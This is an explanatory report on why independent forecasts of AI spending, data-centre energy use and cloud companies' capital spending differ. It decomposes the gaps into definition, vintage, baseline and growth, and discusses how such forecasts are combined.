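# Why independent forecasts of the same AI quantity disagree and how to combine them

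## What counts as a forecast of the same quantity?

Research firms, public agencies and academics forecast how much money the world will spend on artificial intelligence (AI), how much computing equipment and electricity AI will need, and how many people and firms will use it. Their figures for the same year often differ several-fold. In May 2026, the market research firm Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on "AI infrastructure" in 2026 at $1.43 trillion. *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), released in July by its competitor IDC, gives $497 billion for the same year under the same name. The two firms count different things, and Gartner's figure is nearly three times IDC's.

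### What a forecast is about

A forecast's target quantity is what it predicts, specified by what the figure covers, where, for which period and in what unit. "AI infrastructure spending in 2026" specifies the period but little else. Scope is the part of this specification that determines which items, firms, places and uses the figure includes. Gartner's AI infrastructure category includes cloud services, network equipment, chips and devices as well as servers, while IDC's covers servers and storage.

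Estimates of data centre water use show how much such choices can matter. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, separates four quantities, all measured in litres: withdrawals (water taken from a river or aquifer), inputs (water that enters the site), discharges (water that leaves it) and consumption (inputs minus discharges). An analyst must also decide whether to add the water that power stations use to generate a data centre's electricity. In a US case study, Masanet varied the study design only in ways that published US studies had, and the possible results differed roughly 24-fold. Study design includes assumptions about cooling and climate as well as scope, so definitions do not explain all of that difference.

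A loose scope can also cause double counting. Developers often ask about grid connections in several places for one planned data centre. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) warns that planners overstate future demand when they count each request as a separate project.

The unit matters too. In November 2026 Gartner forecast that spending on AI servers would rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027. It attributed part of the rise to higher server prices, so the growth in dollars doesn't show how fast the number of installed machines will grow.

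The baseline is the estimate of the present or recent past from which a growth forecast starts. For 2025, it is $976 billion in Gartner's May release and $318 billion in IDC's. Baselines are also revised. In February 2026, after the year had ended, *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026) still gave IDC's 2025 total as a projection of $334 billion. By April, IDC (2026) had recorded it as $318 billion, about 5% lower. Gartner made a larger revision in the other direction, raising its estimate of all AI spending in 2025 from nearly $1.5 trillion in September 2025 (Gartner, 2025) to $1.76 trillion by May 2026. A revision of that size can come from new data or from a change of scope, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

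A forecast's vintage is the date it was made, which limits what information its makers could use. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) put AI infrastructure spending for 2026 at $1.37 trillion. It raised this to $1.43 trillion in May and $1.56 trillion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The forecast for 2027 rose faster, from $1.89 trillion in May to $2.40 trillion in November, an increase of 27%. A comparison of one firm's January forecast with another's November forecast therefore also reflects ten months of news.

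### Estimates, point forecasts, ranges and scenarios

Published figures also differ in kind, and a single sentence or chart can easily mix them. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy that AI systems use, opens with several figures for data centres in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024. Although this figure is for a past year, it is an estimate because nobody metered all of the electricity. The IEA also projects 945 TWh for 2030 in its base case. For the United States, *TokWatt* cites an estimate of 176 TWh in 2023 and a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028.

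The IEA's base case is a scenario, meaning a projection of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no probability attached. Those assumptions are easily dropped when another document cites the scenario. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), which presents three growth scenarios of its own, cites the IEA's 945 TWh as a forecast that demand "will reach" that level. It then describes its own projection as consistent with the figure. But its projection adds up the demand of leading AI operators, while the IEA's total covers all data centres, so a match is weak confirmation of either.

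A range tells the reader little unless the forecaster gives the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. *TokWatt* reports that US data centres "could use" 325 to 580 TWh, but gives no probability. The range could mean a 90% chance that the outcome falls inside, which would express fair confidence. It could also run from the lowest to the highest of a set of scenarios, in which case the chance of an outcome outside it is unknown.

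A point forecast gives a single number for a future quantity, and statisticians have long complained that such a number is ambiguous. A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome has, at least implicitly, a probability distribution over possible values. The published number might be the distribution's mean (the probability-weighted average), its median (the value with even chances on either side) or its mode (the most likely value). *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how far apart such summaries can be, using a simulated and very volatile asset price. The median of the price's distribution is 0.455 times the mean, while the best forecast for keeping the error small as a share of the forecast is 2.366 times the mean. Forecasters who agreed completely about the probabilities could therefore publish numbers that differ by a factor of more than five.

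Spending on servers is nowhere near as lopsided as that simulated price, so the effect on AI forecasts must be much smaller. Its direction is still fairly predictable, because the mean exceeds the median when a boom could push spending far above the most likely outcome. Neither Gartner's May release nor IDC's July release specifies whether its number is a mean, a median or something else. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) develops a way to infer this from a forecaster's past record, but the method needs a run of forecasts with known outcomes, and the current AI market is only a few years old.

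### Four parts of a gap

Most forecasts of AI quantities come down to a baseline multiplied by growth. For one year ahead,

forecast = baseline × (1 + growth rate),

and for longer horizons the growth factor repeats. Two forecasters can differ in what they count, in the date at which they forecast, in the baseline and in the growth rate. The gap between their numbers is then the sum of a definition gap, a vintage gap, a baseline gap and a gap in assumed growth. (A difference between a published mean and a published median goes under definition.)

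The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms, North and South, forecast worldwide spending on "AI hardware" in 2026, in billions of dollars. North publishes a forecast of 400 in October 2026, and South publishes 240 in January. North's figure includes 80 for network equipment, which South leaves out. South's January figure assumes a baseline of 160 and growth of 50%. In October, South raises its baseline to 180, keeps its growth rate, and forecasts 270. Excluding network equipment, North uses a baseline of 200 and expects growth of 60%.

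| Step | North | South | Gap closed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 400 | 240 | | 160 |
| Take network equipment out of North's figure | 320 | 240 | 80 (definition) | 80 |
| Use South's October update | 320 | 270 | 30 (vintage) | 50 |
| Start South from North's baseline of 200 | 320 | 300 | 30 (baseline) | 20 |
| Give South North's growth rate of 60% | 320 | 320 | 20 (growth) | 0 |

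Half of the original gap was not a disagreement. The vintage gap came from a difference in information and closed when South updated. The baseline gap is a dispute about 2025 that better records could settle. Only the remaining 20, an eighth of the original gap, is a dispute about what happens after the starting point.

The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. If South adopts North's growth rate before North's baseline, the growth gap is 18 and the baseline gap is 32. The total is the same, and the difference is small enough to ignore unless the growth rates are far apart. A missing update is a bigger problem. If South had published nothing after January, its old baseline of 160 would have made the baseline gap look like 60, and an observer would have mistaken outdated information for a disagreement about the facts. When a forecaster has not updated, the best available guide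 to the vintage gap is how much comparable forecasters revised their numbers over the same months.

Such revisions can be split in the same way, into changes in the baseline and changes in assumed growth. Gartner raised its forecast for AI infrastructure in 2026 by about $65 billion between January and May. It raised its 2025 baseline from $965 billion to $976 billion, which accounts for $15 billion of the increase at January's growth rate. The other $50 billion came from raising assumed growth from 42% to 47%. IDC raised its forecast from $487 billion to $497 billion between April and July without changing its baseline, so the whole revision came from growth.

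Differences in baseline and growth can also have opposite signs. IDC's total for 2026 is far below Gartner's, yet IDC expects faster growth, 56% compared with 47%. Two forecasts can also match by accident despite having different baselines and growth rates. For example, a hypothetical baseline of 100 that doubles and one of 160 that grows by a quarter both reach 200.

### Spread and error

Spread is how far forecasts are from one another, and error is how far they are from the outcome. A reader can measure spread as soon as the forecasts appear, but can't measure error until the outcome is known.

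Suppose three forecasters put next year's spending at 300, 305 and 310, and the outcome is 420. The spread is 10, but even the closest forecast is off by 110. If three others had said 250, 400 and 500, their spread would be 250, yet their average of 383 would miss by only 37. A narrow spread shows that the forecasters think alike, but not whether they do so because the evidence is good or because they all read the same evidence.

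A forecast's error can only be measured against an outcome with the same definition. For market totals, the only such figure is often the forecaster's own later estimate. IDC's forecast of $334 billion for 2025 was about $16 billion too high by its own later estimate. Gartner's total for that year has a wider scope, so it can't be used to measure IDC's error.

The measure used to score forecasts also matters. In Gneiting's simulation, one forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts its true mean. Another, the pessimist, forecasts 0.05 every day. The pessimist's average absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, is 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97. The statistician's percentage error is about 18 times the pessimist's. The statistician does worse on absolute error despite knowing more because forecasting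 the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the statistician forecasts the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gives the median has an average absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it by "some" measure is not meaningful, and that either the measure or the feature to be forecast, such as the mean or median, has to be fixed in advance. For AI quantities, where errors of 20% or 50% are common and mostly one-sided in a boom, the choice of measure alone can change how forecasters rank.

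### What "independent" means

Two forecasts are statistically independent when learning that one is too high gives no reason to think the other is too high. This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which Gartner's and IDC's forecasts are independent because they come from separate companies with separate analysts. Forecasts from separate organisations are often not statistically independent, because the organisations rely on the same data.

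Both firms rely on the plans of a few companies. Gartner said in September 2025 that its forecast assumed continued investment by the major hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (usually Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, sometimes with Oracle). IDC advises investors to watch those companies' capital spending guidance as the most reliable leading indicator of near-term demand. If the hyperscalers cut their budgets, both forecasts will be too high, an example of correlated errors.

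Two papers can contain the same forecast. *TokWatt* and *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* come from different teams working on different problems, but both repeat the IEA's forecast of 945 TWh for 2030, so they count as one forecast of that quantity. Clemen and Winkler studied the limits on what dependent sources can add in a 1985 paper, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) lists in its review of more than fifty years of work on combining forecasts.

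### What a combined forecast should deliver

The average of $1.43 trillion and $497 billion is about $964 billion. Nobody buys, sells or measures anything that this average describes, so no outcome could show it to be right or wrong. A combined forecast has to be a number or a distribution for one target quantity, and that quantity has to be stated before the forecasts are combined.

If a forecast is a single number, its makers should say whether it is a mean or a median. A distribution is better because, as Gneiting argues, the future is uncertain and a forecast should express how uncertain. An invented example of a usable forecast is "worldwide spending on servers and storage for AI in calendar year 2026, in current US dollars, as IDC's tracker will record it: median $500 billion, with an 80% chance of falling between $460 billion and $560 billion". A maker of storage equipment might want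 exactly that. A finance ministry asking how much of the world's investment AI will absorb needs a wider scope, and IDC's $497 billion is one component of its answer.

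## Why do forecasts of AI spending differ several-fold?

In September 2025 Gartner forecast that the world would spend $1,479 billion on AI that year. IDC later put the year's spending on AI infrastructure at $318 billion. Gartner's figure is 4.7 times IDC's, but the two firms differ by only about a fifth on servers, the one large item both count.

### What each forecaster counts

Gartner adds up sales at every stage from the chip factory to the end user. Its September 2025 table has nine lines: services such as consulting, application software, infrastructure software, generative AI models, servers built for AI, rented AI servers, AI chips, PCs and smartphones. PCs and smartphones come to $389 billion, over a quarter of the total, because Gartner counts what buyers pay for devices with AI functions built in.

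Total AI spending can grow without anyone buying more, because more products count as AI. Software Strategies Blog's *Data readiness and security are driving AI’s $4.7 trillion run* (2025), an industry analyst's digest of Gartner's client research, lists the assumption that more than 99% of PC processors will have AI functions by 2029, up from 15% in 2024. By then almost all spending on PCs will count as AI spending, however people use them. The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending*, from a trade publication on data centre computing, makes the same point about software, where a database that gains even a minor AI feature moves into the AI total.

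Gartner's forecast leaves out cloud companies' use of their own servers, as John-David Lovelock, the analyst in charge of it, explained in The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast*. For example, when Microsoft runs Copilot on its own machines, the forecast includes the purchase of the servers and the sales of the software, but no rent for the servers.

IDC's figure comes from a quarterly tracker of AI servers and storage, in which servers made up 97.6% of the total in the first quarter of 2026. IDC also publishes a broader AI spending guide that covers software and services, so readers have to check which of the two a figure credited to IDC comes from.

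Forrester (2025), a research firm that advises corporate technology departments, forecasts what businesses will do with their budgets. In October 2025 it predicted that enterprises would defer to 2027 a quarter of the AI spending they had planned for 2026. This prediction and Gartner's forecast of rapid growth could both be right, because in May 2026 Gartner attributed the growth so far mainly to technology companies and hyperscalers and said that other enterprises had yet to spend on a large scale.

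The difference in scope also affects estimates of AI's share of technology spending. Forrester expects AI to make up a fifth of business technology spending in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $4.05T AI forecast and Forrester’s Predictions 2027* (2026). The Next Platform calculates that Gartner's AI total, which includes consumers' phones, equals 41.5% of all IT spending in 2026.

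Commercial publishers of "AI market size" reports form a fourth group, and they also disagree with one another. Software Strategies Blog collects several of their figures. For 2025, Fortune Business Insights estimates $294 billion and MarketsandMarkets $372 billion. Precedence Research estimates $638 billion for 2024, or about $761 billion for 2025 at its own growth rate of 19.2%. The publishers' summaries give each segment's share of the market but don't list what the market includes. Precedence's software share of 51.4% implies software sales of about $328 billion in 2024, while Gartner's September table lists $141 billion, so leaving out phones and chips cannot fully explain the differences.

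Forecasts differ more for narrower categories of AI. Precedence estimates the 2025 generative AI market at $38 billion, while Gartner (2025) forecast in March 2025 that spending on generative AI would reach $644 billion that year, 17 times as much. For agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, several publishers estimate a market of $7 billion to $8.5 billion. Gartner's figure for 2026 is $202 billion because it includes agentic features in ordinary business software.

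Mordor Intelligence, another publisher in the same collection, puts the AI infrastructure market at $101 billion for all of 2026. That figure is hard to defend on any definition, because IDC recorded $90 billion in the first quarter alone. Either Mordor leaves out most of what the cloud companies buy, or its forecast was out of date when the year began.

### Money that appears twice

Gartner's total also counts some money more than once. Suppose, with invented prices, that a chip maker sells $30,000 worth of chips to a server maker. The server maker sells the finished machine to a cloud company for $40,000, and the cloud company rents it out for $12,000 a year. The year's sales add up to $82,000, but the $40,000 already includes the chips, and the cloud company uses the rent to recover what it paid for the machine. Economists avoid this by counting only the value each company adds, here $30,000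 for the chip maker (ignoring its own suppliers) and $10,000 for the server maker.

Gartner's forecast covers both what chip companies make in a year and what server companies make, Lovelock told The Next Platform. "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection," he said. The Next Platform took this to mean that the chip and server figures do not overlap, so it added them, along with rented servers, to get $495 billion of AI data centre hardware for 2025.

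The opposite reading has better support. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), Gartner's note to its July 2026 forecast describes the total as a view across the whole value chain, in which a chip and the server it ships inside both count. That is also the more natural reading of Lovelock's words. The blog advises readers to treat the total as the size of the AI economy, not as end users' budgets. But the total overstates the size of the AI economy too, since national accounts measure an economy by value added so that the chip counts only once.

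Chip sales and server sales probably overlap only in part. In Gartner's September table, chip sales for 2024 are $139 billion and server sales are $140 billion. Chips can hardly account for 99% of a server's price, which also covers memory, networking, power supplies and the maker's margin. Some of the chips must have gone into phones and PCs, into servers sold the following year, or directly to cloud companies that have their own machines built.

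### A bridge from Gartner's total to IDC's

A bridge table lists what to add or remove to get from one figure to another. The one below starts from Gartner's September 2025 forecast of 2025 AI spending and removes what IDC's tracker does not cover. Amounts are in billions of dollars, rounded after the calculation.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's total for AI spending in 2025 | | 1,479 |
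| AI smartphones | 298 | 1,180 |
| AI PCs | 90 | 1,090 |
| AI chips, mostly counted again inside servers and devices | 209 | 881 |
| Services, software and models | 595 | 286 |
| Rented AI servers | 18 | 268 |
| IDC's total for AI servers and storage in 2025 | | 318 |

This leaves only Gartner's line for AI servers, $268 billion, and IDC's total is 1.2 times as large. Services, software and models made up about half of the original $1,161 billion gap, phones and PCs a third, and chips 18%. Double counting of chips therefore matters less to this comparison than differences in what the forecasts cover.

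The same subtraction removes most of the gap for 2024. Gartner's total of $988 billion was 6.5 times IDC's $153 billion, but the server spending within Gartner's total, $140 billion, was only 8% below IDC's figure.

Later figures account for more than half of the remaining $50 billion gap for 2025. Storage explains about $8 billion if its share was the same in 2025 as in early 2026. Gartner also made its September estimate with more than three months of the year left, and then raised it. Its January 2026 forecast of $422 billion in server spending for 2026, a rise of 49%, implies $283 billion for 2025. Its July forecast of $982 billion for 2030, 3.4 times the 2025 figure, implies roughly $289 billion. The July figure closes another $21 billion of the gap and leaves about $21 billion, or 7% of IDC's total.

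That last part may come from what counts as an AI server. In September, Gartner labeled its line as covering servers with GPUs or other accelerator chips. IDC describes growing demand for AI servers with no accelerator at all, such as clusters that run finished models on ordinary processors because it is cheaper. IDC gives no figure for these servers, and its breakdown of "accelerated" servers by processor type leaves no room for them, since it adds up to $87.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, exactly its figure for all AI servers. The difference may also come from chips that cloud companies buy directly. If Gartner's server line misses some of these, subtracting the whole chip line removes real spending.

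### Where the two firms may really disagree

Even with the definitions nearly matched, the two firms' forecasts differ. As of July 2026, IDC expected spending on servers to reach $1,210 billion in 2030 and Gartner expected $982 billion, a gap of $228 billion. About $100 billion of the gap follows from IDC's higher figure for 2025. The other $130 billion or so comes from IDC's more optimistic growth forecast, since it expected spending to reach 3.8 times its 2025 level and Gartner expected 3.4 times.

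Gartner's forecast has since moved above IDC's. Its November release puts AI server spending at $528 billion in 2026, 6% above IDC's July forecast for servers and storage together. It puts 2027 spending at $957 billion, roughly the level that Gartner's July forecast reached in 2030. IDC's July forecast passes $1 trillion only in 2029. Part of Gartner's new figure reflects higher memory prices. Until IDC publishes a forecast made at about the same time as Gartner's, nobody can tell how much of the gap is disagreement and how much reflects news from the four months between them.

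### How Gartner's own forecast moved

Gartner raised its 2026 forecast four times in thirteen months, and raised its 2025 estimate each time. The table is in billions of dollars. The July and October figures come from Software Strategies Blog's accounts of Gartner's client forecasts and from the table in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

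| Date of forecast | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,479 | 2,023 | 37% |
| January 2026 | 1,757 | 2,528 | 44% |
| May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | 47% |
| July 2026 | 1,787 | 2,670 | 49% |
| October 2026 | 1,800 | 2,746 | 53% |

The forecast for 2026 rose by $723 billion in total, $505 billion of it in the first step. Software Strategies Blog treats that step as one more upward revision in a series, but comparing the lines in Gartner's September and January tables suggests otherwise. The changes below are in billions of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

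| Part of the forecast | Change for 2025 | Change for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | +157 | +264 |
| Infrastructure, including devices | +81 | +194 |
| Cybersecurity, a new line | +26 | +51 |
| Software, platforms and data | +14 | −4 |
| Models | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +279 | +505 |

Services account for more than half of the change in both years. In September Gartner expected companies to spend $283 billion on AI services in 2025, and in January, just after the year had ended, it put the figure at $439 billion. A change in scope is a much more likely explanation than a 55% jump in demand in four months, and Gartner's later figures suggest what changed.

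Gartner now divides AI services into direct services, such as consulting projects, and indirect services, which customers buy as part of software and cloud purchases. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects direct services to grow by 15.7% a year and indirect services by 34.5%, reaching a combined $1.25 trillion in 2030. Given May's total of $436 billion for 2025, these rates imply that direct services were about $287 billion that year and indirect services about $149 billion. These amounts are close to September's forecast for all AI services, $283 billion, and the $157 billion that January's forecast added to it. This suggests that Gartner added indirect services between the two forecasts, although the January release mentions no such change.

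The restated figure for 2024 offers a second check. In September 2025 Gartner put that year's AI spending at $988 billion, and by December it had raised the figure to $1,144 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. Because 2024 was long over, the 16% increase must come from a wider scope or better records, not from new expectations about demand. If the same 16% applies to 2025, it explains $233 billion, or five-sixths, of the $279 billion increase in the 2025 figure. Indirect services and cybersecurity alone would explain a little under two-thirds.

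For 2026, the same calculation attributes $319 billion of the $505 billion to the restatement and leaves about $187 billion for new information. Servers are the clearest case of new information, because that category kept its name and presumably its definition. Gartner raised its 2026 server forecast from $330 billion to $422 billion. If it also raised its forecast for the chips inside those servers, the total counts part of that increase twice.

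Between January and October, Gartner's forecast of total AI spending in 2026 rose by $218 billion. Infrastructure accounts for $197 billion of that, while services fell slightly. *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner changed the scope again in July, when it made a separate category for AI agents and assistants that work across different vendors' software and added consumer agents and assistants for the first time. This had little effect on the 2026 total, because the whole category comes to $30 billion in the latest forecast and Gartner moved part of it out of software. The effect on the 2030 total was larger, with the consumer additions raising it by $133 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog.

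Growth rates can also mislead, because a forecaster can raise its growth forecast while lowering its forecast total if its estimate for the starting year falls. In July Gartner raised its 2026 growth forecast for generative AI models from 110% to 117%, but its forecast for their 2026 sales fell from $33 billion in May to $28 billion in the latest release.

Gartner (2026) made a smaller, more ordinary revision when it raised its figure for 2025 spending on rented AI servers from $18.3 billion in the September table to $21.5 billion. The category kept the same name, and the 17% increase is probably about as much as better records can explain in a young market.

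### Gross and net revenue

Two companies can also report different revenue for identical sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the model's developer. Under accounting rules, the developer reports either $100 (gross) or $80 (net) as revenue, depending mainly on which company controls the product before the customer receives it.

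Counting sales through partners in full adds about $20 billion a year to OpenAI's reported revenue, though customers spend the same amount. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the true figure was $50 billion. According to its sources, someone had raised it to $70 billion by counting partner sales in full, as OpenAI's rival Anthropic does. The two companies' revenues therefore need to be put on the same basis before they are compared, because using the $50 billion figure for OpenAI would overstate Anthropic's relative size.

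The choice between gross and net revenue also affects market totals. If a developer reports gross revenue and its cloud partner also books the full sale, an analyst who adds the two companies' revenue counts the same $100 twice. If the developer reports net revenue, its $80 still overlaps with the partner's $100, so the analyst can safely add only the $20 that the partner keeps to the developer's $80.

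Forecasts for a single category can also mislead because it may be unclear which sales the category includes. IT之家's table lists Gartner's forecast for all spending on generative AI models in 2026 as $28 billion, well below OpenAI's annualised revenue on either basis. Annualised revenue exceeds calendar-year revenue when a company is growing fast, but Gartner probably also counts some of OpenAI's sales in other categories, such as agents and assistants or software. The Next Platform guessed in 2025 that Gartner counted developers' pay-per-use access to models as services. Dividing OpenAI's annualised revenue by Gartner's figure for models would give a market share above 100%.

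## Why do forecasts of cloud companies' capital spending differ?

Listed companies report their capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, in accounts that anyone can check. Forecasts of it so agree better than forecasts of "AI spending", which every research firm defines for itself. But forecasts made during 2026 for 2027 still ranged from $920 billion to more than $1.5 trillion.

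The usual reference point is the consensus, which combines the estimates that analysts at banks and brokers publish for each company. *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in June Goldman Sachs put the consensus for 2027 at about $920 billion and argued that it was too low. Goldman's own base case was $1.1 trillion and its high case $1.4 trillion. By late September Goldman expected $1.2 trillion and the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion, according to *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper البيان. In mid-October TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

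### Which companies

Goldman's September forecast covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. TrendForce adds four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX to Goldman's five.

Forecasts that cover different companies can also have similar totals. In July, Morgan Stanley forecast about $1.2 trillion for a group that included SpaceX but not Oracle, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*. In late August, the bank expected more than $1.2 trillion in cash spending from Goldman's five, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026).

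Between those dates, a third figure of $1.2 trillion was published, this time for "global cloud" spending. 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026) presents it as Morgan Stanley's forecast, with growth of 30%. A week later, 东方财富网's *大摩：全球云资本开支2027年料激增29% 算力饥渴下四大巨头产能全线告急* (2026) described the same figure as the market consensus, which Morgan Stanley thought might be too low, with $1.4 trillion possible. Growth of 30% to $1.2 trillion implies about $920 billion in 2026, while Goldman's $1.2 trillion implies growth of 54% from about $800 billion. The totals are the same, but spending by the "global cloud" group of companies starts higher and grows little more than half as fast.

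### Leases and fiscal years

A company can own or lease a data centre. Accountants treat some long leases, called finance leases, as purchases on credit, although the company pays little cash at signing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes cash capital spending, which excludes new leases, from a broader measure that includes them.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each use a different measure of capital spending in their guidance (the spending they tell investors to expect), so adding up their guidance mixes three measures. Amazon's guidance for 2026 is $220 billion of cash spending (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Meta's range includes principal repayments on finance leases (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026), while Microsoft's guidance includes the finance leases themselves (FactSet, 2026).

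In July, FactSet expected Goldman's five companies to spend more than $690 billion in cash in their 2026 fiscal years, while the companies' guidance for calendar 2026, including finance leases and customers' prepayments, came to nearly $800 billion. Part of the gap arises because Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026), published in February, puts Microsoft's spending at about $105 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026. By October, Microsoft's 2026 figure in Fitzgerald's table was $170 billion. The two figures differ because of eight months of news, the treatment of leases and a different twelve-month period.

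Leases make a larger difference to forecasts for 2027. Morgan Stanley estimated in October that they would add $195 billion to the five companies' cash spending in 2027, according to 张 in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. Oracle accounts for $57 billion of this and Google for $27 billion, so leaving leases out distorts comparisons between companies as well as the total. Morgan Stanley's total, including leases and spending by "neoclouds" (younger companies that rent out AI chips), was $1.58 trillion. That total may count some spending twice, because a data centre that one company leases may already be in its owner's capital spending. For this reason, Goldman's economists exclude finance leases where they can.

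The five companies have signed about $820 billion of leases that have not yet begun, according to FactSet. Adding this total to one year's spending would be a mistake because the payments run over many years, up to 19 in Oracle's case.

### AI and other investment

Cloud companies also build things that have little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon spent $78.7 billion, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion, according to Fitzgerald. All the totals compared so far include such spending, so it doesn't explain why they differ, but it matters when a reader compares them with forecasts of investment in AI alone.

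Analysts use two simple methods to estimate how much of this spending is for AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) subtracts what the large US cloud companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all growth since then has been for AI. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, from the credit research firm CreditSights, counts about 75% of the total as AI spending. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the fund manager Vanguard, puts 2022 spending at $159 billion. With that baseline, a 2026 total of $794 billion gives AI spending of $635 billion by subtraction and $596 billion by percentage. A 2027 total of $1.2 trillion gives $1,041 billion and $900 billion. The estimates diverge as spending rises because subtracting a fixed amount gives AI a growing share of the total.

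Goldman Sachs then adds AI investment by private companies and by firms outside the United States, and arrives at $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, about $581 billion of it in the US. The familiar $794 billion therefore understates global AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount. The Goldman Sachs Global Institute builds its estimate from hardware. Its *Tracking Trillions* (2026) uses March projections for Nvidia and forecasts $1,011 billion for 2027: $661 billion for computing equipment, $300 billion for data centres and $50 billion for power. That is close to the $1.1 trillion that the bank's equity strategists forecast in June, but the two figures cover different things.

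### Adding up company plans

The consensus, Goldman's base case and its high case in June all start from about $750 billion in 2026, as their growth rates of 22%, 45% and 89% imply. The three forecasts differ in method.

The consensus comes from company plans. Analysts start with each company's guidance for the current year, then model the next year from orders, construction schedules, equipment prices and expected revenue. Data firms combine the analysts' estimates for each company and add up the results to get the consensus. For 2027, analysts have had to supply the numbers themselves, because by October the companies had given mostly qualitative guidance. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expected spending to "increase significantly".

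For example, Morgan Stanley's July model, described in 赵's *谷歌财报的四个焦点*, forecasts that Alphabet's capital spending will be $375 billion in 2027, compared with the $200 billion midpoint of the company's guidance for 2026. The analysts assume that Alphabet will buy equipment early for a large installation of AI chips in 2028, and that it will raise about $80 billion of new debt by the end of 2027. If either assumption is wrong, the forecast is probably too high.

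The method benefits from what managers know about their own orders, but it assumes that they will carry out their plans and that next year will resemble the plans they have made so far. Analysts hear the same managers on the same calls, so their errors are correlated. Goldman objects that the consensus had been too low two years in a row.

### Comparing AI with railways and cars

Goldman's base case assumes that AI investment will reach the same share of the economy as earlier technologies did at their peak. The June note used 2% to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), with railways and cars as precedents.

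The arithmetic can be roughly reconstructed from Goldman's other figures. Goldman Sachs calculates that $581 billion is 1.8% of US GDP in 2026, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Growth of 5% would bring GDP to $34 trillion in 2027, and two to three per cent of that is $680 billion to $1,020 billion of new investment. Adding the $159 billion that the companies spent in 2022, as a stand-in for their ordinary investment, gives $840 billion to $1,180 billion. The base case of $1.1 trillion is in the upper half of that range.

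The choice of historical precedent largely determines the estimate, because each percentage point of GDP is worth $340 billion, and Goldman's precedents have changed. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), published in December, compared AI with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and found that matching it would take $700 billion in 2026. Company guidance passed that by July. In June the bank used railways and cars as precedents, and in August its economists cited a range of 2% to 5% of GDP. At 5%, the same arithmetic gives nearly $1.9 trillion.

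The comparison also assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as its precedents and that spending reaches or nears its peak in 2027. Past booms provide some evidence of how high spending goes but little of when it peaks. The cloud companies also build abroad, so dividing their total spending by US GDP makes the AI boom look larger than counting only their US spending would.

### What the money would allow

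Goldman based its high case on how much the companies could finance. It added the cash that their businesses will generate in 2027 to the new debt that buyers of investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) could absorb, for a total of $1.4 trillion.

Morgan Stanley estimated in August that the five companies' cash flow in 2027 would be about $1 trillion, so they would need about $400 billion in outside funding to spend $1.4 trillion. By FactSet's figures, new debt in the year to mid-2026 was 32% of roughly $490 billion in capital spending, or about $157 billion, so lenders would have to provide about two and a half times as much in 2027.

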